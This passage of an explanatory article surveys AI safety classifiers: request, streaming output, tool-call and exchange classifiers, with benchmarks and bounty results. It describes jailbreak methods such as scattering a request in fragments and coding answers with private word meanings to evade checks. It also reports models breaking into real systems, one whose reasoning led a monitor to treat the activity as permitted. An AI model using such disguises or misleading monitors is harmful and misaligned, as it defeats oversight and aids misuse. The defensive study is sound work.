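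The developers compared HaloGuard with eight other downloadable classifiers on seven public benchmarks. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. The version with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 90.9, the version with 4 billion averaged 92.1, and the best competitor averaged 87.0.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 4B | Best competitor | Did HaloGuard's data draw on this benchmark's training set? |
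|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.4 | 81.0 | No |
| Aegis | 88.0 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 84.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 99.2 | 100.0 | No |
| WildGuardTest | 96.2 | 88.9 | Yes |

HaloGuard's two largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Its developers had used prompts from the training sets of both as style models and as difficult examples. They excluded the test prompts, so the practice was fair, but it may have made those tests easier for HaloGuard than new traffic would be. This can't explain the whole result, because HaloGuard also did well on OpenAI Moderation and lost on Aegis.

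On average, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The paper gives conflicting results for the larger version. Its abstract reports a false positive rate of 3.5% and a gain mainly in precision, but the detailed results show a rate of 4.7% and a gain mainly in recall, with misses down to 7.7%. A team choosing between the two sizes would need to run its own tests of both.

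In the earlier example with 99,800 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 4.3% would mean about 4,300 wrongful flags instead of 499. The benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, but it would have to be more than 40 times lower to meet the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set for production.

The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. But they used HaloGuard's own policy to decide which label was right, so some of the labels they counted as mistakes may just reflect a benchmark's stricter policy.

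HaloGuard 1.0 doesn't check the model's answers, either while the model is writing them or once they are complete. The developers plan to add output checking later. They describe the current release as a first layer, to be used with trained refusals, limits on which tools an agent may use, and human review.

### Checking the topic first

The two-tier system that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT agent starts with a fast topic classifier that only determines whether the content is about biology. This classifier can screen a request without predicting whether the answer will be harmful. Biology-related content then goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through the policy before it decides. The monitor determines which part of OpenAI's list of biological threats the generated response falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it. The full system is not a request classifier,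 because its decision on harm depends on the response.

| Tier | What it has to recognise | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any content about biology | Prompts and answers representative of live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous help within biology | Deliberately difficult cases, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

False positives have different consequences in the two tiers. About a quarter of the cases that the topic classifier passed on weren't about biology, but they only added to the number the monitor had to check. OpenAI could therefore choose a threshold that caught at least 95% of biology content and accept the false positives. A false positive from the monitor can stop a legitimate user from getting an answer. A miss by either tier can let harmful content through.

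The product of the two recall figures, about 80%, is not a reliable estimate of the whole system's recall. The monitor's test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests may well be higher. The topic classifier's 96%, however, comes from data that resembled normal traffic. Someone who hides the subject of a request might get past the classifier more often, and the request would then never reach the monitor.

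OpenAI was still using a modified version of this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The topic check now covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. It combines an updated version of the older text classifiers with probes that read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them sends the case to the second tier. That should improve recall, but it also gives the monitor more cases to review. The probes can't run until the model has begun processing the text.

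The second tier is now a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI says this model performs about as well as the version used with GPT-5.5, and it now reports results for the two tiers together. The separate recall figures from 2025 still help explain the design, but they describe older classifiers.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its complete set of safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. The test gives a rough idea of how the safeguards perform together, but it counts the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so it doesn't measure how much the two tiers contributed.

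### How the bank fraud fares at this layer

A request classifier with a fraud policy should catch a request that openly asks for help with fraud, and HaloGuard has a category for fraud and social engineering. A topic check limited to biology would let the same request through without sending it to the monitor for further review, however accurate that monitor was.

The disguised request is much harder to classify if the user claims to need the email for a bank's staff training. HaloGuard's harmless examples include fraud-prevention training, but its developers required that they contain no practical instructions for committing the crime. A finished imitation email breaks that rule, so a classifier that followed the rule would block both the criminal and a real security team.

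The request classifier may catch a user who asks for an answer in disguised terms, because the user has to explain the disguise somewhere and a policy like Sharma and colleagues' rule on ciphers could flag that explanation. It is less likely to catch the request if the agreed meanings sound like ordinary business language.

A classifier that reads only the latest message misses both the escalating and split versions. If it also read the earlier turns, it could detect the escalation, but it would then be a conversation classifier.

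## Screening the answer before it is released

A request classifier has to predict how much help the model will give, whereas an output classifier can assess that help directly because at least part of the answer already exists. The developer first has to decide whether to hold the answer until the check finishes or show it to the user while the check is still running.

### Holding the answer or checking it as it streams

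Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and its answer is 600 tokens long, about the average in the Claude traffic that Sharma and colleagues measured. If the product holds the answer until the classifier has checked all of it, the user waits 12 seconds plus the time the classifier takes. If the classifier checks the answer as it streams, the first words appear almost at once. But if harmful instructions begin at token 300 and the classifier stops the answer 20 tokens later, the user has already received those 20 tokens.

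| | Hold the whole answer | Release sentence by sentence | Stream every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first words | The whole answer and the check | One sentence and its check | Almost none |
| Evidence for the decision | The complete answer | The answer up to the end of the sentence | The answer up to the current token |
| What the user keeps after a flag | Nothing | The sentences that passed | Everything before the flag, including any harmful text |

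*SentGuard* (2026) describes the middle option. A small buffer collects tokens until they form a sentence, a classifier checks the sentence while the model continues writing, and the product releases only sentences that pass. The user can still receive a harmful sentence if the classifier can recognise the harm only from later sentences.

The damage from a late flag depends on the kind of harm. A password or home address fits in twenty tokens, while that much of a long laboratory procedure is of little use to anyone. A product that handles personal records therefore has more reason than a general chatbot to hold its answers until they have been screened.

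Holding an answer also gives the classifier better evidence. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming checks lack the later text, so they block sensitive but harmless answers and are weaker against jailbreaks. A lesson on bank fraud might open by quoting a fraudulent email and then explain how to recognise it. A classifier with the full answer can tell that this is a lesson, whereas a streaming check may stop it during the quotation.

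Developers can turn an ordinary classifier into a streaming one by running it repeatedly as the answer grows, but this repeats a lot of computation. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, simulated this by resubmitting the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 600-token answer, that means 19 passes over about 6,100 tokens, ten times the length of the answer. Storing the results of earlier passes would avoid much of this work. Their streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, processes each token once, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the answer's length. *PGuard* (2026) reduces computation further by scoring only once every few tokens, on the grounds that harm usually shows in phrases and passages, not in single tokens.

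When a check flags part of an answer, the system can have the model try again instead of ending the answer. Zhao and colleagues connected their streaming check to CARE, a system that holds back a 40-token buffer, deletes flagged text and has the model retry up to five times. They tested it with a small Qwen model answering harmful and harmless prompts, and the share of answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average. Rated quality also rose, so the rewritten answers in this test were not just blunt refusals.

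### Checking a tool call before it runs

An agent's tool call is an answer that a program carries out. Nobody can recall an email once the agent has sent it, so the check has to finish before the call runs. Delaying a tool call is also easier than delaying prose, because no one is reading it word by word and the software needs the complete arguments anyway.

A classifier built for text may miss what matters about an action. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases an entire disk. Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, even though the command is irreversible in any context.

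For tools that can do serious damage, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) suggests checking whether the agent is authorized to use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive values come from trusted sources, and whether policy allows the action. In the bank fraud, the classifier would need the recipient list as well as the email, because sending an imitation notice to one colleague for review is very different from sending it to 10,000 customers.

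*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a check that runs before each tool call. A language model receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the call's complete arguments, and notes on what the tool does. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, so the agent's own justification can't influence the decision. The model then allows or blocks the call, and a block ends the run. If the check crashes, times out or returns an invalid result, the system also blocks the call, which engineers call failing closed.

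Harm can come from a third party as well as from the user. A prompt injection in a web page, for example, may lead an agent to send out its user's files. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore uses a classifier that predicts, for each tool call, whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call itself is safe. Checks like these run at the same point as an output classifier, but they use the request and the history as well as the proposed action.

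Delays add up when an agent makes many calls. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that first applies fixed rules, which take about 0.1 milliseconds, and then runs a small language model, which takes about 800 milliseconds, so running the model on 100 calls would add about 80 seconds. The system skips the model for tools it treats as safe, such as reading files and searching the web, partly to avoid false positives. That exemption carries some risk, because a search query can send private information to an outside service. The small model was also trained on only 273 examples.

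When the same system blocks a call, it removes it and tells the agent that the operation isn't permitted. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a system that instead returns the classifier's feedback and lets the agent refuse the task or propose a safer call, which is then checked too. This lets a legitimate task continue after a simple mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool. It also gives a misused agent more attempts, so a developer would want to limit retries.

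### Labels that cover the whole answer

Streaming checks are harder to train than checks on complete answers. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph on how banks write to their customers, then one continues with a fraudulent email and the other with advice on spotting fakes. A labeller marks the first answer harmful and the second harmless, so the same opening appears in the training data under both labels.

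Suppose a classifier is trained to predict an answer's final label at every token. If the same opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless answers, the classifier's best prediction at that point is a 50% chance of harm. That may be a fair forecast of how the answer will end, but it is a poor reason to stop an answer that contains nothing harmful so far.

A classifier trained only on complete answers also does badly on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on complete answers. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it had the full text, and about 37% when the researchers applied it after every token. Part of the increase probably comes from the number of checks, since each one is another chance of a false flag.

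One remedy is to label individual tokens. Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence of an answer, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. This takes little effort but is crude, because it marks an ordinary word like "account" as harmful whenever it appears in a harmful sentence.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the point where each answer turns harmful. They cut the answer after each token and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. A separate model then judged the text up to that token without guessing what came next. This second test was needed because some models produce harmful continuations even from a harmless opening. The researchers took the first token flagged by both tests as the start of the harm and labelled every later token harmful.

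### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues kept the labels for whole exchanges and changed how training uses them. Their probe takes the activations from every layer of the protected model at token $t$ and joins them into one long list of numbers, $\psi_t$. It then computes a raw score $z_t$ and converts that score into a probability of harm:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

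Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores correspond to higher probabilities. The activations at each answer token also reflect the request, so this probe is strictly an exchange classifier. However, a check that reads only the answer has the same training problem.

The first change is to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag:

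$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The second change is to give more weight to the positions where the averaged score is highest. For an exchange of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=16}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

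$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the highest scores. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1.

For example, suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. The probe then rates the opening as harmless and the end as harmful.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the softmax weights |
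|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange really is harmful, the probe is right at all three positions, but equal weights would penalise it heavily for calling the opening harmless. The softmax weights put 99.8% on the last position, so the opening adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm, and the softmax weights roughly triple its penalty. This suits a streaming check, because in use one false flag is enough to cut off the rest of an answer.

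The loss still penalizes the probe if it rates every position in a harmful exchange as harmless. If all three scores were −4, each position would carry a third of the weight and the loss would be about 4. Training therefore still pushes the probe to score at least one position as harmful.

In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. It needs only one stored number, the previous average $e_{t-1}$. In its usual form it is

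$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the newest score. The next table uses invented scores, with $\alpha = 0.2$, a threshold of 1 and a starting average of −4.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −4 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running average | −4.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
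| Flag? | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Token 3 has the highest raw score in the sequence, but it is isolated, so the average stays well below the threshold. The later scores are lower, but four in a row are enough to trigger a flag. Smoothing always adds some delay. With a plain 16-token average, a steady rise from −4 to 4 would take 11 tokens to cross the same threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break their systems, none of whom had contributed training data. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, with fewer layers, or with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. The new loss worked better than the 2025 method, which trains on the highest score so far and can be hard to optimise because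 each update uses only the highest-scoring position.

The test counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point. Some attackers may already have received useful text by then, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how often attacks succeed.

The probe adds little computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

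### How early streaming checks detect harm

Zhao and colleagues measured timing on 813 answers for which human annotators agreed on the first unsafe or controversial sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within that sentence in almost 86% of cases. It raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. Its average F1 was about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete answers. Harm was harder to detect in reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before answering. On 569 samples that included them, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

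The 86% figure has no fixed false positive rate. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) gives one in a later comparison on the same 813 answers. It introduces ToRA, a lightweight check for models that people run on their own machines, and compares it with Qwen3Guard-Stream and with SingProbe, a streaming check from the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026).

| System | Harmful answers detected at 5% false positives | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% |
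|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

At the 1% limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell in the right place 43.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for ToRA. Part of this difference may arise because Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two suspicious tokens to raise a flag, while ToRA needs one. The 1% limit is well above the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat at which Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers, and a threshold strict enough to reach 0.1% would probably delay the flags further.

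A trial of ToRA also suggests that labels marking where the harm starts mainly make detection earlier. Without them, the check still detected 85% of harmful answers at the 5% limit, but its median delay rose from 5 tokens to 25. This was a single training run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Li and colleagues' streaming content monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 0.95 after reading, on average, 18% of an answer's tokens. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens. On test data built the same way as its training data, the largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones.

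The monitor stops an answer once it has counted $k$ harmful tokens. As $k$ increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Unlike a running average, this count never goes down. If the monitor wrongly marked one harmless token in a thousand, a harmless 10,000-token answer would reach a count of about ten, enough to stop it at any setting the researchers considered. An average, or a count over a limited window, would therefore suit long answers better.

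An early flag isn't always accurate. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers where it was easy to locate. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor tended to flag the answer before that token. Stopping early does no damage if the answer is about to turn harmful, but it can also cut off harmless answers that begin similarly. Fang and colleagues blame training on token labels, which they think teaches classifiers to react to keywords.

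Their own method does not use token labels. It takes a classifier trained on complete answers and applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find features that are more active in harmful text. Its flags came closer to the human marks. On answers, its average F1 was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming check. Nearly all of that lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It matched the same competitor on Aegis 2.0 and scored lower on BeaverTails. The evidence for better timing is therefore stronger than the evidence for better overall accuracy.

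Common test data may also favor checks that flag answers too soon. The *SingProbe Technical Report* notes that most harmful answers in existing data turn harmful near the start, so a classifier can appear fast just by flagging openings too readily. Its benchmark, SingStreamBench, therefore puts long safe passages of background information or disclaimers before the harmful part. A good check must let those passages through and then flag the harmful part promptly. Anyone choosing a streaming check should test it on answers like these and on harmless answers with the same openings.

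### Judging the answer alone

A user can invent a job, an emergency or a research project to justify a request. The story may lead the model to write a working fraudulent email, but a classifier that receives only the answer can assess the email without being influenced by the story. The classifier doesn't receive true explanations either, so it would assess the same email no differently if a bank's security team had requested it for good reasons.

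Answers also seem easier to label consistently. Zhao and colleagues found that safety benchmarks disagree more about requests than about answers. They suspect that some benchmark designers let borderline requests through because they expect the model to answer safely, while others prefer to block them before the model answers.

In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) used models that accept images as well as text to test whether judging answers reduces needless refusals. Their main data contained 2,194 harmful queries, and the model responded to 847 of them (about 39%) with a refusal or a safe warning. A guard that perfectly recognised harmful requests would have blocked all of those safe responses too.

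Li and Zhan's system, OutGuard, trains a small classifier on each layer's activations, using labels for whether the answer was harmful. The classifiers that perform well then vote. The table gives results for LLaVA 1.6, one of the two models Li and Zhan tested. LoD is an existing guard that judges the input, and they also retrained it on OutGuard's answer labels.

| Guard | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers blocked |
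|---|---|---|
| LoD, original | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| LoD, retrained on answer labels | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Most of the drop in needless blocks came from changing the labels, because the retrained LoD achieved it as well. But the drop came with more missed harm. On this test, OutGuard missed far more harmful answers than the original LoD, which caught nearly all of them by blocking most safe answers too. Li and Zhan still conclude that OutGuard doesn't compromise detection.

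The count of safe answers also includes the model's own refusals. Blocking a refusal makes little difference to the user, who gets no help either way, so these figures overstate the practical benefit. XSTest, a set of questions that sound harmful but aren't, is a better guide to ordinary users' experience. OutGuard's refusal rate on it was 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. The other guards' rates ranged from 71% to 100%, so OutGuard did best but would still be unusable on questions like these.

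OutGuard isn't a pure output classifier either, since the activations carry information about the request. Li and Zhan describe it as deciding before the answer is complete, but their formulas use the activations for every token of the answer. A developer who followed those formulas would have to hold the answer until the model had finished generating it. The decision took about 0.2 seconds on average.

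An output classifier fails when a harmful answer looks innocent without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could tell the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, or to answer in metaphors that only the request explained. In the bank fraud, the request might make an everyday word stand for customers' passwords, so that the answer looks like notes on an ordinary mailing. Even a "yes" can be harmful if it confirms a dangerous detail in the request.

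An output classifier can detect some disguises from the answer itself, such as the ciphers covered by Sharma and colleagues' rules. But when ordinary words are given a private meaning, the answer looks like innocent text, and a classifier that blocked it would also have to block the innocent text it resembles.

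## Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic turned to exchange classifiers after testers got past a request classifier and an output classifier that were running side by side.

### Two gaps between separate checks

One attack that Cunningham and colleagues found, which they call *reconstruction*, hides the request. The user breaks a forbidden question into fragments and scatters them through a long harmless text, and the model joins the fragments and answers. No single fragment is enough to make the request classifier flag the prompt. The output classifier could still flag a plain answer, so attackers had the model disguise its answer too when necessary.

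The other attack, *output obfuscation*, disguises the answer, and an output classifier can't decode it if the key is in the request.

In the bank fraud, suppose the word that stands for customers' passwords is "leaflets", and the model explains how to collect leaflets. With a request $x$ and an answer $y$, separate checks flag the exchange if

$$s_{\text{request}}(x) > a \quad \text{or} \quad s_{\text{answer}}(y) > b$$

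The provider could catch this exchange through the answer only by setting $b$ so low that the classifier also flagged ordinary advice about leaflets. It could catch the exchange through the request only by flagging anyone who gives a word a private meaning, including novelists and people who design puzzles. An exchange classifier scores the request and answer together, so $s(x, y)$ can be high for this exchange and low for a novelist's request and the answer to it, which no choice of $a$ and $b$ can achieve.

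### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise also makes the model's work harder, since it has to decode the question, solve it and encode the answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The model got 74.2% right without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer.

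Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Counting only the score above guessing, Opus 4 kept about 15% of its ability under one attack and 49% under the other. Someone using the first attack would get answers to hard questions only slightly better than guesses. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the request, so that kind of disguise could reduce the model's ability by a different amount.

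*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found that jailbreaks can greatly reduce a model's accuracy in mathematics. On the hardest problems in a standard test set, two jailbreaks cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40%, and another cut it by more than 80%.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks, using harmless questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers tried each jailbreak with ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. This is partly because stronger models are better at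 decoding. In a review of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The loss also depends on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a benchmark that mostly tests recall of biology. In a preliminary trial on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Disguises may therefore hinder long technical work, even with a model that answers single questions almost as well with a disguise as without one.

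Zhu and colleagues recommend against relying on this loss in a safety case, which is a company's argument that a model is safe enough to release. Their evidence comes from one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks they tested don't get past current classifiers. Still, the advice seems right. A provider that relied on disguised requests getting worse answers would have to measure the loss again for every new model, and the trend is toward smaller losses.

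### How the exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier scores the prompt before the model writes anything, as a request classifier does. It then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt and the rest of the answer so far as context. A high score on any batch can stop the answer.

Reprocessing the whole prompt for every batch would take a great deal of compute. With the average Claude input of 19,300 tokens, a 600-token answer and a hypothetical batch size of 50 tokens, the classifier would read the prompt once alone and then twelve more times with the growing answer, about 255,000 tokens in all. Prompt caching, which stores the results of earlier passes, cuts this to about 19,900 tokens.

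The classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing request classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the answer as well as the prompt. A team that already has a good request classifier could try the same before collecting new data.

Cunningham and colleagues expected that judging the request and answer together would help with requests scattered in fragments, because the model often joins the fragments in a form that resembles the ciphers their request classifiers had learned to block. When the answer is in code, the classifier has already read the key in the request.

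But the classifier also has to apply the key. A small model might read the rule about leaflets and still treat the answer as advice on leaflets, so the benefit of extra context depends on how capable the classifier is.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by offering outsiders bounties to find universal jailbreaks. The outsiders tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

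| | Separate checks | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Model that checks the answer | A smaller internal model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks, as reported by the testers | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
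| Refusals on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Compute used by the classifiers | 100 | 150 |

Per query, testers found vulnerabilities about 2.1 times as often in the separate checks as in the combined one. Anthropic's summary describes this as cutting successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. That wording is loose, because the researchers counted attack strategies rather than individual attempts. A tester may send thousands of failed queries while developing one strategy, which then works repeatedly. The figures measure how hard it was to find a working strategy, not the success rate of an average attempt.

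The counts are also small. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if both systems were equally vulnerable, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities should have turned up there. Testers found two. If $X$ is the number that falls on the exchange classifier by chance, then

$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^{k}\, 0.755^{\,15-k} \approx 0.25$$

A split this favourable or better would therefore occur about one time in four even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older system. The 95% confidence interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about one nineteenth of the older system's rate to about twice that rate. The attacks that worked on all eight questions add little evidence, since a split of four to one or better would occur by chance nearly two times in three.

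This calculation treats queries as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is. A tester who finds one weakness will probably try variations on it, so vulnerabilities come in clusters, which makes lopsided splits more likely by chance. Even if queries were independent, a team would need roughly 1.8 million on each system for an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

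Later results also favour exchange classifiers. Two systems built around them had six high-risk vulnerabilities between them in 767,000 queries. Adding these results to the exchange classifier's total lowers the probability of such a favourable split to between 4% and 5%. But the later systems also used newer classifier models, and their testers worked with different bounties and four new questions, so the pooled figure can't show that reading the request and answer together caused the improvement.

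The original comparison can't either, even with larger counts, because the two systems protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in models could bias the result either way. Opus 4 may have refused more of the attacks by itself, but as the stronger model it may also have given more detail when the content was disguised, which would help attackers reach the required level.

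The difference in classifier size is a more serious problem. The older system checked answers with a smaller model, whereas the exchange classifier used Haiku to judge the request and the answer together. Some or even all of the improvement could come from checking the answers with a better model. Cunningham and colleagues did not test a Haiku-sized classifier that read only the answers, which would have separated this effect from the benefit of seeing the request too.

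The larger model also accounts for the 50% rise in compute, which applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole service. If the separate checks had added 20% to the compute needed to run the model they protect, the exchange classifier would add 30%.

A smaller problem is that the researchers counted a tester's queries only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them. They did this to leave out people using the free access for something else. But a very successful attacker might also be refused less than 5% of the time, and leaving out that attacker's queries would make a weak system's vulnerability rate look higher than it was.

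The figures for live traffic are based on far more data. In the first week after each system's launch, the separate checks refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, or 35 fewer per 100,000. The traffic wasn't identical, but a lower rate makes sense because two classifiers have two chances to refuse a harmless query by mistake. The lower rate also means that the exchange classifier didn't get its better red-team result simply by blocking more of everything.

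### When context misleads the classifier

Extra context can also cause a classifier to make the wrong judgement. Many products search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents in this way changes a classifier's judgement of the same answer.

She et al. collected 54,179 answers that eight models had given to harmful requests. Five classifiers then judged each answer twice, once with the original request and once with the request plus five passages from Wikipedia. Three of the classifiers were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, given Llama Guard's instructions. They call these classifiers output guardrails, but the classifiers are exchange classifiers because they also read the request.

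The passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on average, with a range of about 5% to 15% across individual classifiers. The researchers labelled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. If that sample is typical, the passages turned about 5.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and corrected about 3.0%, a net loss of just over two correct verdicts per hundred.

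A single passage caused most of the changes in the classifiers' judgments, so adding more made little difference. Passages on the same subject as the request usually caused more changes than random ones. The researchers also tried having the classifiers reason for longer and warning them about the added context, but neither helped much. A classifier that did well on bare requests and answers may therefore do worse in a product that adds documents.

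The protected model's own explanations can do far more damage. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. A configuration error had given the exercises internet access. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that its internet access was simulated.

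Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript. The monitor was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a filter. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Anthropic concludes that the reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

The comparison covers one transcript, and the monitor was checking for reckless behaviour by the model, not misuse by a user. Both runs also included the user's messages and the tool results. The result is strong evidence against trusting the model's account of its own actions, but it doesn't show that a classifier would do better without the request. A user's cover story might bias an exchange classifier in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test this.

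Another incident from the same assessment supports showing the monitor the model's reasoning instead. An internal research model broke into a third party's system, and the monitor flagged the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in the user's messages, the tool calls or their results. If Anthropic had hidden the reasoning here as well, the monitor would probably have missed the incident. For reviews after the fact, a company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either run, at about twice the cost.

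A classifier that must approve actions before they happen needs a narrower selection of context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may take an action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, as in the tool-call check described earlier, and also removes tool outputs because they may contain hidden instructions.

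Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's text and the tool outputs, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Removing the request makes the classifier harder to mislead but less useful, because the request is often the only evidence that the user gave permission.

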